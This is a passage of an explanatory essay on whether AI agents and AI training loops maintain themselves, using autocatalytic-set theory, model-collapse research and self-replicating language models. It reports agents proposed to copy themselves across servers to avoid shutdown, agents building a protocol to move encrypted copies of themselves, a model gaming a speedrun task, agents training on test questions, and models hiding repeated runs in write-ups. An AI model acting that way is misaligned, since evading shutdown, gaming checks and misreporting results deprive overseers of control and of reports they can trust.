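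Some evidence suggests that the files affected what the agents did. A statistical measure of content could barely distinguish the agents' self-directed writing in early April, but by mid-May each agent's work formed a more distinct cluster. The experiment stored what the agents learned as text and did not retrain the models, so the agents' accumulated memories probably contributed to the difference. The agents remained hard to tell apart in conversation with one another.

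People provided all three kinds of help during the run:

| What people did | Kind of help | Effect on the agents' own upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $600 and later $15 a day | Energy and materials | None |
| Created accounts that agents could not open | Background conditions | None |
| Built tools and sensors that agents had asked for | External upkeep, in part | Agents still determined some features |
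| Repaired failures | External upkeep | Replaced it for the parts repaired |
| Rewrote the agents' prompts | External upkeep | Replaced it for the parts rewritten |

The classification comes from applying the definition. A sensor that a person builds at an agent's request depends directly on that request, as the website group's tools depend on the planner's brief. But if a person diagnoses and fixes a crash, the agent may have contributed nothing. To judge how far the agents maintained themselves, we would need to know how often people gave each kind of help.

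Responsibility for the interval between wakings did move from the researchers to the agents. Early on, the scaffold woke sami every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget was spent on waking up only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents change it themselves.

Changes to the prompts make the behavioural results hard to interpret. The agents ran on a modified version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose standard prompt describes the agent as a personal assistant and forbids it to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life. They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read. The number of messages the agents sent on their own initiative then rose steeply. Masumori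 and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new description. The agents could also learn about the project during the run and sometimes discussed it.

The budget tested only whether the agents could earn enough money to keep running. An empty account would have stopped them, but their files would have stayed on the disk, so "death" here was a rule the researchers had chosen. To test closure, the researchers could keep paying the allowance and stop all human repairs. If the agents' tools and notes still worked after months of changes to the websites they used, that would be good evidence that the agents maintained them.

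### Agents that pay their own way

Some researchers think agents will soon earn enough to do without a sponsor. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties:

- It can carry out tasks without human oversight in real time.
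- It can obtain and spend enough resources to run without a fixed sponsor.
- It can move or copy itself to other computers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

An agent covers its costs when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends in that period on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 a week. The figures come from different systems, so they do not show that either made a profit, but they suggest that breaking even is possible for some kinds of work.

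Whoever controls an agent's server or account can switch it off, even if the agent is profitable. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent could escape this by using its income to start copies on other computers. Its lineage would persist if new copies appeared faster than anyone could shut them down.

Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent of the work to a professional standard. Models have become much more capable since then, but other problems may be harder to solve. Small errors can accumulate over a long job, and an agent that modifies itself can lose abilities it already had. Researchers also lack benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together.

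Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-funding is too difficult by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or only some of the time. Masumori and colleagues found a different difficulty in OpenLife, where a model that was good at solving assigned problems was much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it to continue.

The company iLands runs a much larger commercial version of the same idea and counted 77,508 active agents by 23 October 2026. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, describes the credits that agents spend as "basically metabolism" in a statement shared by Smith (2026). Tang values 1,000 credits at about a dollar of computing and says an average agent spends about 230 credits a day. At that rate, a new agent's initial 3,000 to 10,000 credits would last roughly two to six weeks. An agent that runs out enters a recoverable state called Deep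 Rest. Tang adds that the company covers much of the cost of running the agents.

Some of these agents look for work by emailing strangers. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) quotes one that had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and had received no orders in 26 days. Others find customers. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes commissioning an article about what it costs to be an agent, partly out of curiosity about agents that pay for themselves. Sales driven by curiosity may become rarer as the novelty wears off.

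### Is renting a server like eating?

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents can achieve "self-sustenance" by spending their earnings on computing and on the work of other agents, and that this makes them capable of self-maintenance. The comparison with eating has some appeal, because an agent uses computing to earn money to buy more computing, much as an animal uses energy to find food that gives it the energy to find more.

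The rent for a server pays for electricity, cooling, and technicians who replace broken disks. Only the electricity resembles food, and getting it is at most like eating. Metabolism is what the body does with the food afterwards.

In Kauffman's work-constraint cycle, a cell uses some of the energy from its food to rebuild its own constraints. An agent on a rented server runs on electricity that flows through chips it neither made nor repairs. For the hardware, paying the rent is more like paying for a ventilator than like metabolism, because someone else maintains the chips.

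The disk does not depend directly on the agent, even if the agent pays the technician who replaces it. A defender could give the agent some credit for the repair because its payment causes the technician to act. But the technician's work comes between the payment and the working disk, and the payment can determine whether the repair happens without guiding it. Similarly, a patient's wages can pay for a ventilator and keep it running, but they do not make it part of the patient's closed system.

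This answer assumes that dependence must be direct, which is open to question. Without that requirement, the server might be part of the agent's closed system, but so might the technician, the hosting company and the agent's customers, because money connects them all. The closed system would then be an economy in which the agent is a small and probably replaceable part, which would not support the claim that the agent maintains itself.

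People also buy food and medical care, but we don't say they live on paid life support, because their bodies do most of the upkeep with what they buy. An agent could do something similar by using rented computing to keep its own prompts, notes and tools working. That upkeep is closer to "metabolism" than the income is, although the files would stay intact if the upkeep stopped.

Earning money is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for closure. A trading program with fixed code might pay for its server for years without rebuilding any part of itself. An agent that receives an allowance might earn nothing and still belong to a group whose members maintain one another's files. Whether the computing is funded by a grant, an allowance or a sale makes no difference to closure, just as a dog's metabolism works the same way whether the dog hunts or its owner feeds it.

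Income matters more for control. An agent with many customers does not stop when one sponsor loses interest, but its hosting company can still switch it off. Agents on separate servers could reduce that risk by restoring one another after a failure. The agents in OpenLife built a protocol for this, under which the group must agree that an agent's host has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent may move to another server. If it worked, the agents would do some of one another's upkeep, which earning money alone would not achieve, but they would still need people to run the new server.

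## Collectively autocatalytic sets

Closure of constraints does not limit outside supplies, and a system can have closure even if it could never have built itself from them. A second test, from research on the origin of life, requires that the system be able to build itself from those supplies.

The test grew out of a puzzle about where the first enzymes came from, since cells need enzymes to run their chemistry at a useful speed, but only cells make enzymes. In 1971, and more fully in 1986, Stuart Kauffman proposed that a group of molecules could make more of itself if each molecule sped up the formation of others, without any molecule having to copy itself. He called such a group an autocatalytic set and argued that a varied enough mixture would almost certainly contain one.

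*Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, 2022) describes the model behind this argument. Molecules are strings built from two kinds of block, 0 and 1, and they can join end to end or split in two. For example, 000 and 11 can join to make 00011. Every molecule has the same small probability, P, of catalysing any given reaction. As the maximum length increases, the number of reactions grows faster than the number of types of molecule. With strings of up to three blocks, there are 14 types and 20 ways to cut one in two. With up to ten blocks, there are 2,046 types and 16,388 ways.

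Each reaction also gains potential catalysts as the number of molecules grows. At first only isolated reactions are catalysed, then small clusters of reactions. *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* compares the next stage to a phase transition, in which a few more catalysed reactions suddenly connect the clusters into one giant network.

### Food, reactions and catalysts

Kauffman described these sets informally, and researchers have interpreted his description in different ways. The mathematician Mike Steel gave it an exact form in 2000. Steel and Wim Hordijk later developed the definition, which Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, sets out in full. It starts from a catalytic reaction system, which consists of four lists:

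- X, the types of molecule;
- R, the reactions that turn some molecules into others;
- C, which molecules catalyse which reactions;
- F, the food set, which contains the molecules that the surroundings supply freely.

The "closure" of the food set has nothing to do with closure of constraints. It means the food plus everything that a given set of reactions can build from it, in any number of steps and with or without catalysts. A set of reactions is a RAF set (short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated") if every reaction in it meets two conditions:

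- All of its inputs are in the closure of the food set.
- At least one of its catalysts is in the closure too.

Suppose the food set contains a and b, and there are three possible reactions:

- r1: a + b → c, with d as the catalyst;
- r2: c + b → d, with c as the catalyst;
- r3: a + c → e, with g as the catalyst.

No reaction makes g. To find the largest RAF set, an algorithm starts with all the reactions and removes those that fail:

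1. It works out the closure of the food set. From a and b, r1 makes c. With c available, r2 can make d and r3 can make e, so the closure is a, b, c, d and e.
2. It checks each reaction. All the inputs are available, and so are the catalysts of r1 and r2. But g is missing, so the algorithm drops r3.
3. It repeats both steps with the reactions that are left. The closure is now a, b, c and d, and r1 and r2 still pass. Nothing more has to go, so the answer is r1 and r2.

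The repetition is necessary because dropping one reaction can deprive another of an input or a catalyst. If no reactions survive, the system contains no RAF set. The method is fast enough for large networks. In *Algorithms for detecting and analysing autocatalytic sets*, Hordijk, Smith and Steel (2015) ran it on a chain of 10,000 reactions in 23 seconds, and an improved version took 5 seconds. The problem becomes much harder if some molecules can also block reactions, but it remains manageable when there are only a few of these inhibitors.

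### Starting from nothing but food

Once some c and d are present, r1 and r2 sustain each other. Two runs of r1 and one of r2 turn two molecules of a and three of b into one extra c and one extra d. The set can replace what it loses as long as food keeps arriving and the reactions produce c and d faster than they are lost.

With only food present, though, neither reaction has its catalyst. Reaction r1 needs d, which comes from r2, and r2 needs c, which comes from r1. The set can start only if r1 first happens twice without a catalyst, because r2 uses up one c and needs another as its catalyst. This is chemically reasonable, since catalysts speed up reactions that would otherwise happen slowly. Once there are two c, r2 can make the first d, which speeds up r1.

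Some sets don't need this kind of luck. In a constructively autocatalytic set, or CAF, the reactions can occur in an order in which each already has a catalyst when it first occurs. Our example would be a CAF if a could also catalyse r1. At the other extreme, *Self-sustaining autocatalytic networks within open-ended reaction systems* (2015) uses the term pseudo-RAFs for sets that could keep going but could never form from food. Suppose r1 made two molecules of c from a and d, instead of one from a and b. Making c would then require d as an ingredient, and making d would require c. A mixture that already contained both could grow, but one that contained only food would never change.

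A RAF set is irreducible if it contains no smaller RAF set. Our example is irreducible because each of its reactions fails without the other. If the surroundings supplied g, r3 would also pass the test, and the largest RAF set would contain all three reactions. That larger set would still contain the irreducible set of r1 and r2, to which r3 would contribute nothing.

Hordijk and colleagues found statistical evidence that some large networks in Kauffman's model contain millions of irreducible sets, with two such sets sharing about half their reactions on average.

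The RAF test does not check whether a set makes its molecules faster than it uses them up. However, Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) proved in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* that every RAF set that is not a CAF contains a subnetwork able to increase all of its own molecules at once. In a second paper, *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (2026), they searched for the smallest such subnetworks, called autocatalytic cores. A single irreducible RAF set of about 50 reactions contained up to 5,000 of them. The smallest self-sustaining unit in a network therefore depends on whether we define it as an irreducible RAF set or an autocatalytic core.

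### Lifson's objection

In 1997 the chemist Shneior Lifson wrote that "Kauffman's error was to increase M at constant P", where M is the maximum length of the molecules and P is the probability that a given molecule catalyses a given reaction. Raising the maximum length greatly increases the number of possible reactions, so if P stays the same, each molecule has to catalyse implausibly many of them. Kauffman's 1971 simulations began to produce autocatalytic sets when P was about 0.003. At that value, a molecule would catalyse about 49 joining reactions on average if the maximum length were 10, and more than 110,000 if it were 20. Real catalysts are far more selective. Lifson argued that the average number of reactions per catalyst should stay constant instead, and that Kauffman's conclusion would then no longer hold.

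Steel replied in 2000 by proving that the average number of reactions each molecule catalyses does not have to grow exponentially. If it grows with the square of the maximum molecule length, RAF sets become almost certain. In 2004 Hordijk and Steel found in simulations that linear growth is enough, and Steel and Elchanan Mossel proved this in 2005. In practice the required level is almost a hundred times lower than the theory predicts, according to *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in Models*. With molecules of up to 20 blocks, each needs to catalyse only one or two reactions on average. If the chance of catalysis is one in a million, about 65,000 types of molecule are enough.

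This answers Lifson for molecules of realistic size, but not for his own condition taken literally, because Steel also proved that if the average stays below a certain constant, the chance of finding a RAF set falls towards zero as the molecules get longer. Lifson was also right about CAFs, which require exponential growth, and Hordijk points out that Kauffman's early work had in effect considered only CAFs. The reply succeeds because the modern definition lets some reactions happen uncatalysed at first.

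Another weakness of the model is that it assigns catalysts at random, whereas a real molecule's shape determines what it can catalyse. Hordijk and colleagues report that RAF sets remain likely when a catalyst must match the site of the reaction, and when only the longest molecules can be catalysts.

A set can also meet the formal definition without ever becoming established in a real mixture. The first uncatalysed reactions may take too long, or competing reactions may use up the food. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* summarises a related problem that the chemist Leslie Orgel raised about early metabolic cycles. Reactions without enzymes tend to have low yields, and the losses compound with each step. Ten steps with a yield of 50 per cent each would leave about a thousandth of the starting material. The RAF test ignores reaction speeds and yields, so passing it shows only that a network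 has the right structure.

### RNA, peptides and bacteria

Chemists have built small autocatalytic sets. Hordijk describes the first, which Dirk Sievers and Günter von Kiedrowski made in 1994 from two pieces of genetic material, A and B. Each piece is three letters long, and A sticks to B because their letters pair up. Two B pieces line up along a double piece, AA, which helps them join into BB. Heating separates the two strands, and BB then helps two A pieces join into another AA.

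In 2004 Gonen Ashkenasy and colleagues made a set of nine peptides, which are short proteins. They started from a 32-amino-acid peptide known to help make itself and designed 81 variants. They calculated how well each variant would help form every other, which gave 6,561 combinations, and used the results to choose the nine. In 2012 Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues made a set of 16 RNA catalysts, each about 200 letters long, which formed in a mixture that at first contained only their fragments. A set made entirely of inorganic molybdenum compounds followed in 2020.

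These experiments show that molecules can sustain one another's production, but they are weak evidence that this happens in random mixtures. The chemists chose most of the RNA and peptide sequences to fit together. They also supplied large, specific fragments as food, so in most cases a single joining reaction completed a catalyst.

Biologists have also looked for RAF sets in living cells. A bacterium's metabolism alone does not contain one if enzymes are the catalysts, because building enzymes also takes genes and ribosomes. In 2015 Filipa Sousa and colleagues avoided this problem by treating cofactors as the catalysts. Cofactors are the metals and small molecules that many enzymes carry, and they often do the actual catalysis. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, just over 40 cofactors catalyse the nearly 1,800 reactions of the RAF sets that the team found.

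Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues (2020), in *Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism*, applied the same approach to a network of 5,994 reactions from microbes that live without oxygen. The size of the largest RAF set depended heavily on the food set:

| Food set | Reactions in the largest RAF set |
|---|---|
| Metals and simple inorganic compounds | 8 |
| The same, plus four small organic molecules such as acetate | 16 |
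| The same, plus eight organic cofactors that early life probably used | 914 |
| All the organic cofactors in the network | 1,335 |

Xavier and colleagues then examined two microbes whose way of life resembles that of the earliest cells. With all the organic cofactors supplied, the largest RAF set had 394 reactions in one and 209 in the other. The two sets shared 172 reactions, and 120 of these formed a RAF set by themselves. They interpret the overlap as a trace of chemistry older than proteins and RNA.

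The jump from 16 reactions to 914 makes that interpretation less secure, because it comes from supplying complicated molecules that present-day cells must make themselves. The results do not show where those molecules came from before there were cells. Some cofactors also matter much more than others. Without NAD, which carries electrons, the largest set shrinks by about half, but leaving ATP out of the food does not change the set's size because the other reactions can make ATP.

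### Can an autocatalytic set evolve?

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen considered almost the same idea as Kauffman's but rejected it. He accepted that networks of proteins that catalyse one another might form easily, but thought they could not evolve because they have nothing like a gene to pass on small improvements.

Vera Vasas and colleagues made a similar case in 2010 using a model of molecular clusters that grow and split. Each new cluster inherits a share of the old mixture, a crude kind of heredity. They found that this copying was so inaccurate that selection could not maintain the better mixtures.

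Two years later Vasas and colleagues, now including Kauffman, found a partial solution to the problem in *Evolution before genes*. They simulated networks with several separate cores, each a loop of molecules that could sustain itself. A rare uncatalysed reaction could start a new core, and a cluster could lose one when it split. Clusters with different combinations of cores then competed. But each core carries only one bit of heritable information, since a cluster either has it or does not, while a gene a thousand letters long can carry two thousand bits. The researchers therefore doubted that such networks could keep evolving without limit, but thought they might have led to genes.

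Hordijk considers Eigen's criticism resolved and cites a 2021 experiment that tested variants of Vaidya's RNA sets in microscopic droplets. This conclusion seems too strong, because the researchers who ran the experiment concluded that evolution is possible in principle but depends on trade-offs, such as between how fast a network grows and how much it varies. *Long-term behaviours of Autocatalytic sets* (2020) lists evolvability among the questions still under debate.

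The dispute matters for the origin of life, but less for deciding whether something maintains itself, because a set that could never evolve might still replace its own molecules indefinitely.

### Catalysts as constraints

By the definitions, a system can be a RAF set without having closure of constraints, or have closure without being a RAF set. Some researchers still treat autocatalytic sets as a special case of closure, for two reasons. A catalyst changes the speed of a reaction and comes out unchanged, so it is a constraint in Montévil and Mossio's sense. Kauffman's 1986 definition also already includes something like their idea of direct dependence, because it requires a member of the set to catalyse a last step in the formation of each member.

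In our example, c and d depend directly on each other and could form a closed set of constraints, but there are two complications. First, r2 uses up some molecules of c while others catalyse it. Each catalyst molecule comes out unchanged, but the stock of c shrinks until r1 refills it, and a constraint does not count as unchanged if a separate process has to make up the loss. This matters little if the stock is large, since one run of r2 barely alters it. Second, closure requires r1 and r2 to work on different time scales, and the RAF test does not. Von Kiedrowski's AA and BB form by the same kind of step, probably at similar speeds, so they may be a RAF set without closure if the time-scale requirement is read literally.

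RAF sets and closure differ more when catalysts come from the food set. If food molecules a and b combine to make c, with a as the catalyst, this one reaction is a RAF set even though it makes no catalyst. It has no closure, because nothing in it maintains anything else. *Autocatalytic Sets and the Origin of Life* suggests excluding such cases by requiring that food molecules not be the only catalysts. Even then, a single molecule that catalyses its own formation from food would be a RAF set, whereas closure needs at least two constraints.

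| Requirement | RAF set | Closure of constraints | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes some of its own catalysts or constraints | No | Yes, at least two | Closure |
| Everything in the set helps to produce another member | No, r3 could belong | Yes | Closure |
| Members act on different time scales | No | Yes | Closure |
| Every reaction or process has a catalyst or constraint | Yes | No | RAF |
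| The system could be built from its supplies | Yes | No | RAF |
| Parts decay | No | No | Neither |
| The system makes its own boundary | No | No | Neither |

Neither definition requires molecules to decay, but decay matters in practice. A RAF set whose molecules lasted forever would still pass the RAF test, but it would not need to replace any of them to persist.

A RAF set in a test tube does not need to make its own boundary, because the glass keeps the molecules close enough to react. RAF theory can treat a cell's membrane as another catalyst, since the membrane speeds up the reactions inside by stopping the molecules from drifting apart.

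The requirement that every reaction have a catalyst can be relaxed. *Self-generating Autocatalytic Networks* (Cowing, 2024) reports an extension of the theory in which some reactions need several catalysts and others need none. Chemical organization theory, a related approach, requires neither catalysts nor a food set.

The RAF test has an advantage in disputed cases because a computer can settle the answer once the four lists are fixed. But researchers have some choice over what goes in the lists. In *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, Golnik and colleagues prove that any set of reactions that can build all its inputs from food becomes a RAF set under a suitable choice of catalysts. A positive result therefore means little without separate evidence of what catalyses what. That evidence is harder to get outside chemistry. Researchers have applied the idea to ecosystems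 and economies, where "catalyst" can mean anything that speeds something up.

A group of AI agents can pass the test easily. Suppose one agent drafts a report, a second edits it and a third translates it. If we count the customer's request and the model's weights as food, each step has its input, and the weights can serve as the catalyst for every step. The three steps then form a RAF set, and even a CAF, although no agent helps to produce or maintain another. The extra condition about food catalysts would exclude this set. These conclusions come from applying the definition, not from a published study.

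The group of agents that looks after a website might fail the RAF test even though its files could form a closed set of constraints. Its planner needs a memory file or an earlier prompt to know its job, and it cannot produce either from the model and the scaffold alone. If we count those files as inputs, the group is a pseudo-RAF, which can continue once an operator has started it but could not have formed from its supplies. A stronger model might work out the job from the website and write a rough first version of each file. A researcher could test this by deleting everything the agents had written, leaving the supplies in place and seeing whether the group rebuilt itself.

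## AI systems that train AI systems

The agents that maintain the website do not make their model's weights, which a developer trained and supplied. But developers now use models to write training data and training code, so the weights may come from a separate loop in which each model helps make the next.

### A training loop in five steps

We can write such a loop as a catalytic reaction system, although the steps and the verdicts on them are an application of the RAF definition, not a published result:

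1. Training: text + computing power → model, with training code as the catalyst.
2. Writing: prompts + computing power → raw data, with the model as the catalyst.
3. Checking: raw data + computing power → checked data, with a grader as the catalyst.
4. Retraining: checked data + computing power → successor, with training code as the catalyst.
5. Coding: prompts + computing power → training code, with the successor as the catalyst.

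A grader is a person or program that decides which of the model's outputs are good enough to learn from. We can count text as an input because the model learns from it, although training does not use up text the way a reaction uses up molecules.

Suppose the food set contains only human-written text, prompts and computing power. No step makes a grader, so the RAF algorithm removes checking. Without checked data, retraining can't produce a successor, and coding can't run without one, so both are removed. Training is then removed because nothing makes the training code. Writing is removed last because it has no model, which leaves no steps in the set.

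The loop can avoid this result if the successor learns from raw data, or if it writes graders as well as training code. Either change produces a RAF set, but the set cannot start without help, because training a successor requires code that itself comes from a successor. A chemical set with the same circular dependence can start through a slow uncatalysed reaction, but training code does not appear by chance, so people wrote the first version.

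The successor could also take over the first model's writing. The loop would then pass the RAF test without the training step, and so without any human-written text, because the test doesn't measure data quality.

If the food set also contains training code, graders and the company's staff, every step passes. Training passes even by itself, so a company that trained one model and then closed would have a RAF set. The rule that food must not supply all the catalysts would exclude that case. It would still allow training and writing together, because the model that catalyses writing is a product of the set, even though no model in that pair of steps helps to make another.

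| Food set | Steps that pass | Must a model help to make another? |
|---|---|---|
| Text, prompts, computing power | None | – |
| The same, plus graders | All five | Yes |
| The same, plus graders and training code | All five, or training alone | No |
| The same, plus graders, code and staff | All five, or any other work the staff can do | No |

Putting the staff in the food set makes the test trivial, because people can catalyse any step. A car factory would also pass if steel, electricity and workers counted as food. Listing "staff" as one item also combines many kinds of work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, an attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI to list what people at a leading AI company do, divides the research alone into more than sixty tasks. It is more informative to ask which items in the food set the loop could produce for itself.

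### Learning from a predecessor's text

A series of AI models, each trained only on text from the one before, tends to lose information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this decline model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and found that rare things disappear first. If an expression makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs, there is about a 37 per cent chance that a thousand outputs will not include it, in which case a model trained only on those outputs cannot learn the expression from them or pass it on. In the simplest mathematical case, the models end up repeating a single output for ever.

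They also retrained a small language model repeatedly, each time on text generated by the previous version, and it became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. The decline was minor when each generation was also trained on a random tenth of the original text.

Later research has therefore concentrated on mixtures of human and model-written data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data for round t as (1 − λ)D + λp, where D is human data, p is the current model's output and λ is the model's share. Collapse is inevitable if λ is 1 in every round, but a mixed loop can remain stable if λ stays below a limit that depends on the task. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, finds that collapse persists even with a small share of model-written data, at least in the limiting case that its mathematics covers.

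In practice, some mixtures work well. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models of up to three billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text let a model reach the same accuracy five to ten times faster than web text alone. Models trained only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch did notably worse, and mixtures containing these textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict.

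Despite this success, human text remains in the food set, because a rephrased page starts as a page from the web. The invented textbooks, which are closer to the loop's writing step, gave poorer results. Kang and colleagues also trained only one generation of models, whereas collapse builds up over several.

### What the grader brings in

Checking the data can prevent collapse, even without new human text. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied loops in which a grader rejects poor outputs before each round of retraining. They proved for a simple statistical model that retraining then moves the model towards the centre of the grader's knowledge. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the two is at most ρ²ᵏ times its starting value (with ρ less than 1), plus some sampling noise. An unbiased grader therefore leads the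 model to the truth. A slightly biased one may improve the model at first and later make it worse.

Yi and colleagues tested this with a program that generates handwritten digits. It first learned from 500 real images, then retrained for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its own output, as chosen by a grader. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator that had learned from 60,000 real images. But the grader had also learned from 60,000 real images, so real data still entered the loop through the grader instead of the training set. Graders that had seen fewer real images produced smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

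*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which model output checked by a grader was better training material than unchecked output, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. But *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies for collapse assume that someone controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the data, or has the correct answers. In the RAF test, making these assumptions means adding graders or staff to the food set.

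A loop could get some of this knowledge without people. A program that runs a model's code and reports whether it works can provide information the model lacked, and a model could write that program. This would take the grader out of the food set, but only for work that a program can check.

### Writing better training code

Models can already do part of the coding step. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, given a brief prompt by a researcher, had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training, and Sol adapted it. An OpenAI employee estimated that this saved two researchers perhaps two weeks of work.

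Models can also improve training code when the goal is easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Fable cut the record time for training an image classifier from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. Fable also violated the intent of the task, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade its work to find the real improvement. *ImportAI 449* reports similar behavior on an earlier benchmark, where some agents asked to train other models used the test questions as training data.

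Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The technique in that paper lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper, and each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The figure rises to 35 per cent under a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and the model seems to have copied older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

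Both models also repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully. This misreporting is as serious for the training loop as the low scores, because a model that inflates its own results cannot replace the grader.

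Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, but this was not enough to solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds in two case studies that agents can make progress where success is easy to verify but cannot yet handle open-ended research.

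These findings cover only one target method and may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. On the evidence so far, a model can write some of the training code, but the loop still depends on people to supply many of the methods and check the results.

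### A language model with offspring

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built a much smaller loop, in which a language model does almost nothing except reproduce. The model writes out a short program, called the genome, that trains a new model to write that same text. Von Neumann's self-copying automaton also used its description both as instructions to follow and as something to copy.

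Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring genomes from each model, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. None of the altered genomes worked, because almost any change breaks a program. When Hintze added text that the program ignored, some errors in that text did no harm, and later generations inherited them.

Selection could also improve the copying. In a population of 100 models that started with a deliberately poor copier, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations.

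In the RAF test, we can count the genome as an input because the new model learns from it. The lineage is then a pseudo-RAF, because it could never have formed from computing power and standard software alone. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome for Hintze. If we count the genome only as a catalyst, the lineage is a RAF set, although somebody still has to write the first genome.

These models encode almost nothing beyond their genomes. Hintze also tested whether a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, could be used to train a child on its own unchecked output. Qwen3-0.6B-Base is one of the smallest pre-trained models available. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, while the child was trained on about two billion. The child copied the genome well, but on tests of knowledge and ability its margin above chance was only about a third of its parent's. It matched its parent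 least on kinds of text that the parent rarely produced unprompted, much as theories of model collapse would predict.

Producing that child takes about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one such card. The experiment covered only one generation, and the results do not show whether more training would close the gap. They suggest that a loop without graders or fresh human text would use a lot of computing time to produce a weaker model.

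### Does it matter that nothing builds itself from scratch?

Hintze's models rely on machines and software they did not make, so one could object that they do not sustain themselves. Hintze replies that no known organism builds itself from scratch. People need amino acids their bodies cannot make, and viruses need a host cell's machinery.

The reply is right that dependence alone proves little, since both the RAF test and closure allow it. But a virus depends on its host in a different way than a human body depends on amino acids. The body uses amino acids as material, which its own ribosomes assemble into proteins, while a virus has no ribosomes and uses its host's.

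Hintze calls the environment of the small models "the box". It runs each genome and then prompts the new model to write the next one. Hintze compares the box to physics and chemistry, because it applies the same rules to every model, but elsewhere compares it to a host cell. The host cell is the better comparison because the box, unlike the laws of physics, needs upkeep, as it is software on a computer that people have to maintain.

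The reply therefore works for replication but not for self-maintenance. Hintze tests the biochemist Gerald Joyce's definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", and explicitly drops the word "chemical". Hintze then treats self-replication as enough for "self-sustaining". This lets viruses count as alive, which some biologists would accept, but it removes the part of the definition that might have required a system to maintain itself.

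Hintze also suggests that language models come close to autopoiesis because they write code and data for training other language models. This description is fair for the writing and coding steps, but it omits the graders, the hardware and the people who decide what to train. A cell would have to supply the equivalents of these itself or do without them.

### Replication without maintenance

A model that copies its weight file replicates without closure, since neither copy maintains the other. In Hintze's lineage, the genome shapes the training that produces a model, and the model shapes the writing that produces the next genome. Training presumably takes much longer than writing, so the time scales differ as closure requires. If we treat each new genome as a renewal of the old one, as Saborido and colleagues treat parents and offspring, the genome and the model could form a closed set. Within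 a single generation they do not, because the new genome does not help maintain the model that wrote it, which would remain on the disk even if all its offspring failed.

A lineage can also copy itself quickly and still die out. In one experiment, Hintze selected models for how fast they replicated. A variant that barely trained its model, and so replicated in very little time, filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

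Selecting for an assigned task can damage the copying process more gradually. One lineage learned to steer a simulated agent that catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. It did this perfectly after 107 steps, but the resources needed to make each copy had doubled because selection did not favour copies that needed fewer. In another lineage, the models started with 100 facts that they could recall but did not need for reproduction. After 300 steps, they correctly answered questions about only 84 of them.

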